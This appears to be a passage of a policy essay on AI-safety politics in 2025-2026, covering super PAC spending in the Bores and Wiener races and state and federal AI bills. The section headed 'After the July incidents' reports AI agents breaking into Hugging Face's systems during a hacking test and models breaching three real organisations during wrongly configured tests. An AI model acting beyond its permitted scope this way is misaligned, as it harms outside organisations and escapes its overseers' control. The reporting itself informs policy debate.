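Pooling money this way helps an industry deal with free riders among its own companies. A company that might leave the lobbying on one bill to its competitors can join a fund that threatens opponents in every state. The fund can also influence legislators it never spends against, if they have heard what happened to someone else. Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, set the example in 2024. It spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who lost his seat, and many politicians took the campaign as a warning.

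The safety side now had super PACs too. Anthropic partly funded some of them, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, promised $3.5 million more. This was a large change from 2024, when Anthropic only hesitantly endorsed SB 1047 and foundations paid for much of the expertise behind the bill.

Anthropic's money also makes the safety side harder to describe as a diffuse interest. Anthropic might gain if its rivals had to publish safety plans like its own, as Stigler would have expected. But Bores, the candidate its money helped most, had also proposed taxing AI use and equity in frontier AI companies to compensate workers who lost their jobs. A company interested only in its profits would probably have supported a candidate whose proposals would cost it less.

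### Alex Bores in New York

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district, and Leading the Future made him its first target. In December, while Hochul was negotiating over the RAISE Act, the group released an advertisement that accused the bill of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". The primary was still six months away, so Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* suggested that the advertisement was also aimed at Hochul.

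By mid-June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Alex Bores, and committees with some Anthropic funding had spent more than $10 million supporting him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Spending kept rising until the vote on June 23. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* put total spending by AI super PACs in the race at more than $27 million. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million of this, and the safety groups spent well over twice as much.

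With most of the votes counted, Bores had 35 percent and the winner, Micah Lasher, had 39.

Lasher was the favourite from the start, so Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry beat him. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had been Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, provided at least $10 million for Lasher's campaign, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous.

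Much of the advertising against Bores concerned his former job at Palantir and donations from its employees. Palantir's work for the immigration authorities is unpopular with Manhattan Democrats, and Bores said he had left because of it. Leading the Future could have attacked him for regulating AI instead if it had thought that would turn voters against him. Its choice fits the polls, which found AI regulation popular.

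The industry did not clearly gain an ally in Lasher, who told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not be taking his cues from either of them. The effect on other legislators might matter more than the seat. Bores had warned that the spending would frighten them away from AI bills, and some may now hesitate to sponsor one. But anyone who looked at the spending totals would see that Bores's sponsorship had brought him more than twice as much help as opposition.

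### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener had wanted Nancy Pelosi's seat for years. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed a rival, Connie Chan, in May 2026. Wiener still led the June primary by double digits. In November he led 55 to 44 percent when Chan conceded, with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Chan expected the margin to narrow.

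Wiener's victory shows that a politician can take on the AI industry in its home city and still win, but it is much weaker evidence that voters rewarded him for doing so. He had represented San Francisco in the state senate for years and was well known for his work on housing. Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026) emphasised his strong local base, particularly among gay and transgender voters. The statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) mentioned AI once, in a long list that included health care, clean energy and high-speed rail.

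The race did not test the super PACs' power as Bores's did, because at the time of the New York primary he was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed.

The two results together offer little evidence of how writing an AI safety law affects a candidate's chances. Both men wrote such laws and ran in safe Democratic districts, and one lost by four points while the other won comfortably. Their local support, opponents and endorsements differed so much that the results could easily have been the same if neither had written a bill about AI. It seems safe to conclude only that sponsoring such a bill does not end a political career, and that $8 million of hostile advertising did not lead to a heavy defeat.

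### After the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

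For supporters of SB 1047, this was close to the kind of event they had described, although nobody is known to have been hurt. It also exposed a weakness in the laws passed after the veto. Without an injury, the companies would have had to report under SB 53 only if its exception for deceptive models applied, which depends on how the models behaved. SB 1047 would have fitted these cases better because its definition of an incident did not require anyone to be hurt.

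On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory federal regulation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This was a smaller reversal than it sounds, because the company had already preferred federal rules in its 2024 letter to Wiener. But by September 2026 members of Congress had a draft that included compulsory audits, so a company that asked for binding rules had some chance of getting them.

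The movement towards a federal rule began before the incidents, though they probably made it harder for a developer to argue that voluntary promises were enough. Large companies were lobbying for a federal rule in May, and Obernolte and Trahan published their audit requirements the month before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that expects more laws like Illinois's has reason to prefer one national rule even if its models never cause an incident.

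A better test of a company's intentions is whether it would accept a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further. Such a law would protect the public nationwide, but developers would still face separate contests in fifty states. A company should be able to accept this if it mainly wants consistent safety standards, but will oppose it if it wants to stop the states from regulating.

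In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was by then reworking her joint bill with Obernolte, now called the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build other AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

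In an NBC exit poll from the same elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is the best sign so far that AI has become a voting issue. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the answers don't show how many voters were worried about a catastrophe. Even so, if Culpepper's argument is right, developers should do worse in Congress than they did in Sacramento in 2024.

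More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, which plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants developers to report incidents and the government to have the power to halt a dangerous release.

President Trump could still veto any bill. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto. Trump's December 2025 order was meant to weaken strict state laws, which a federal minimum would leave in force.
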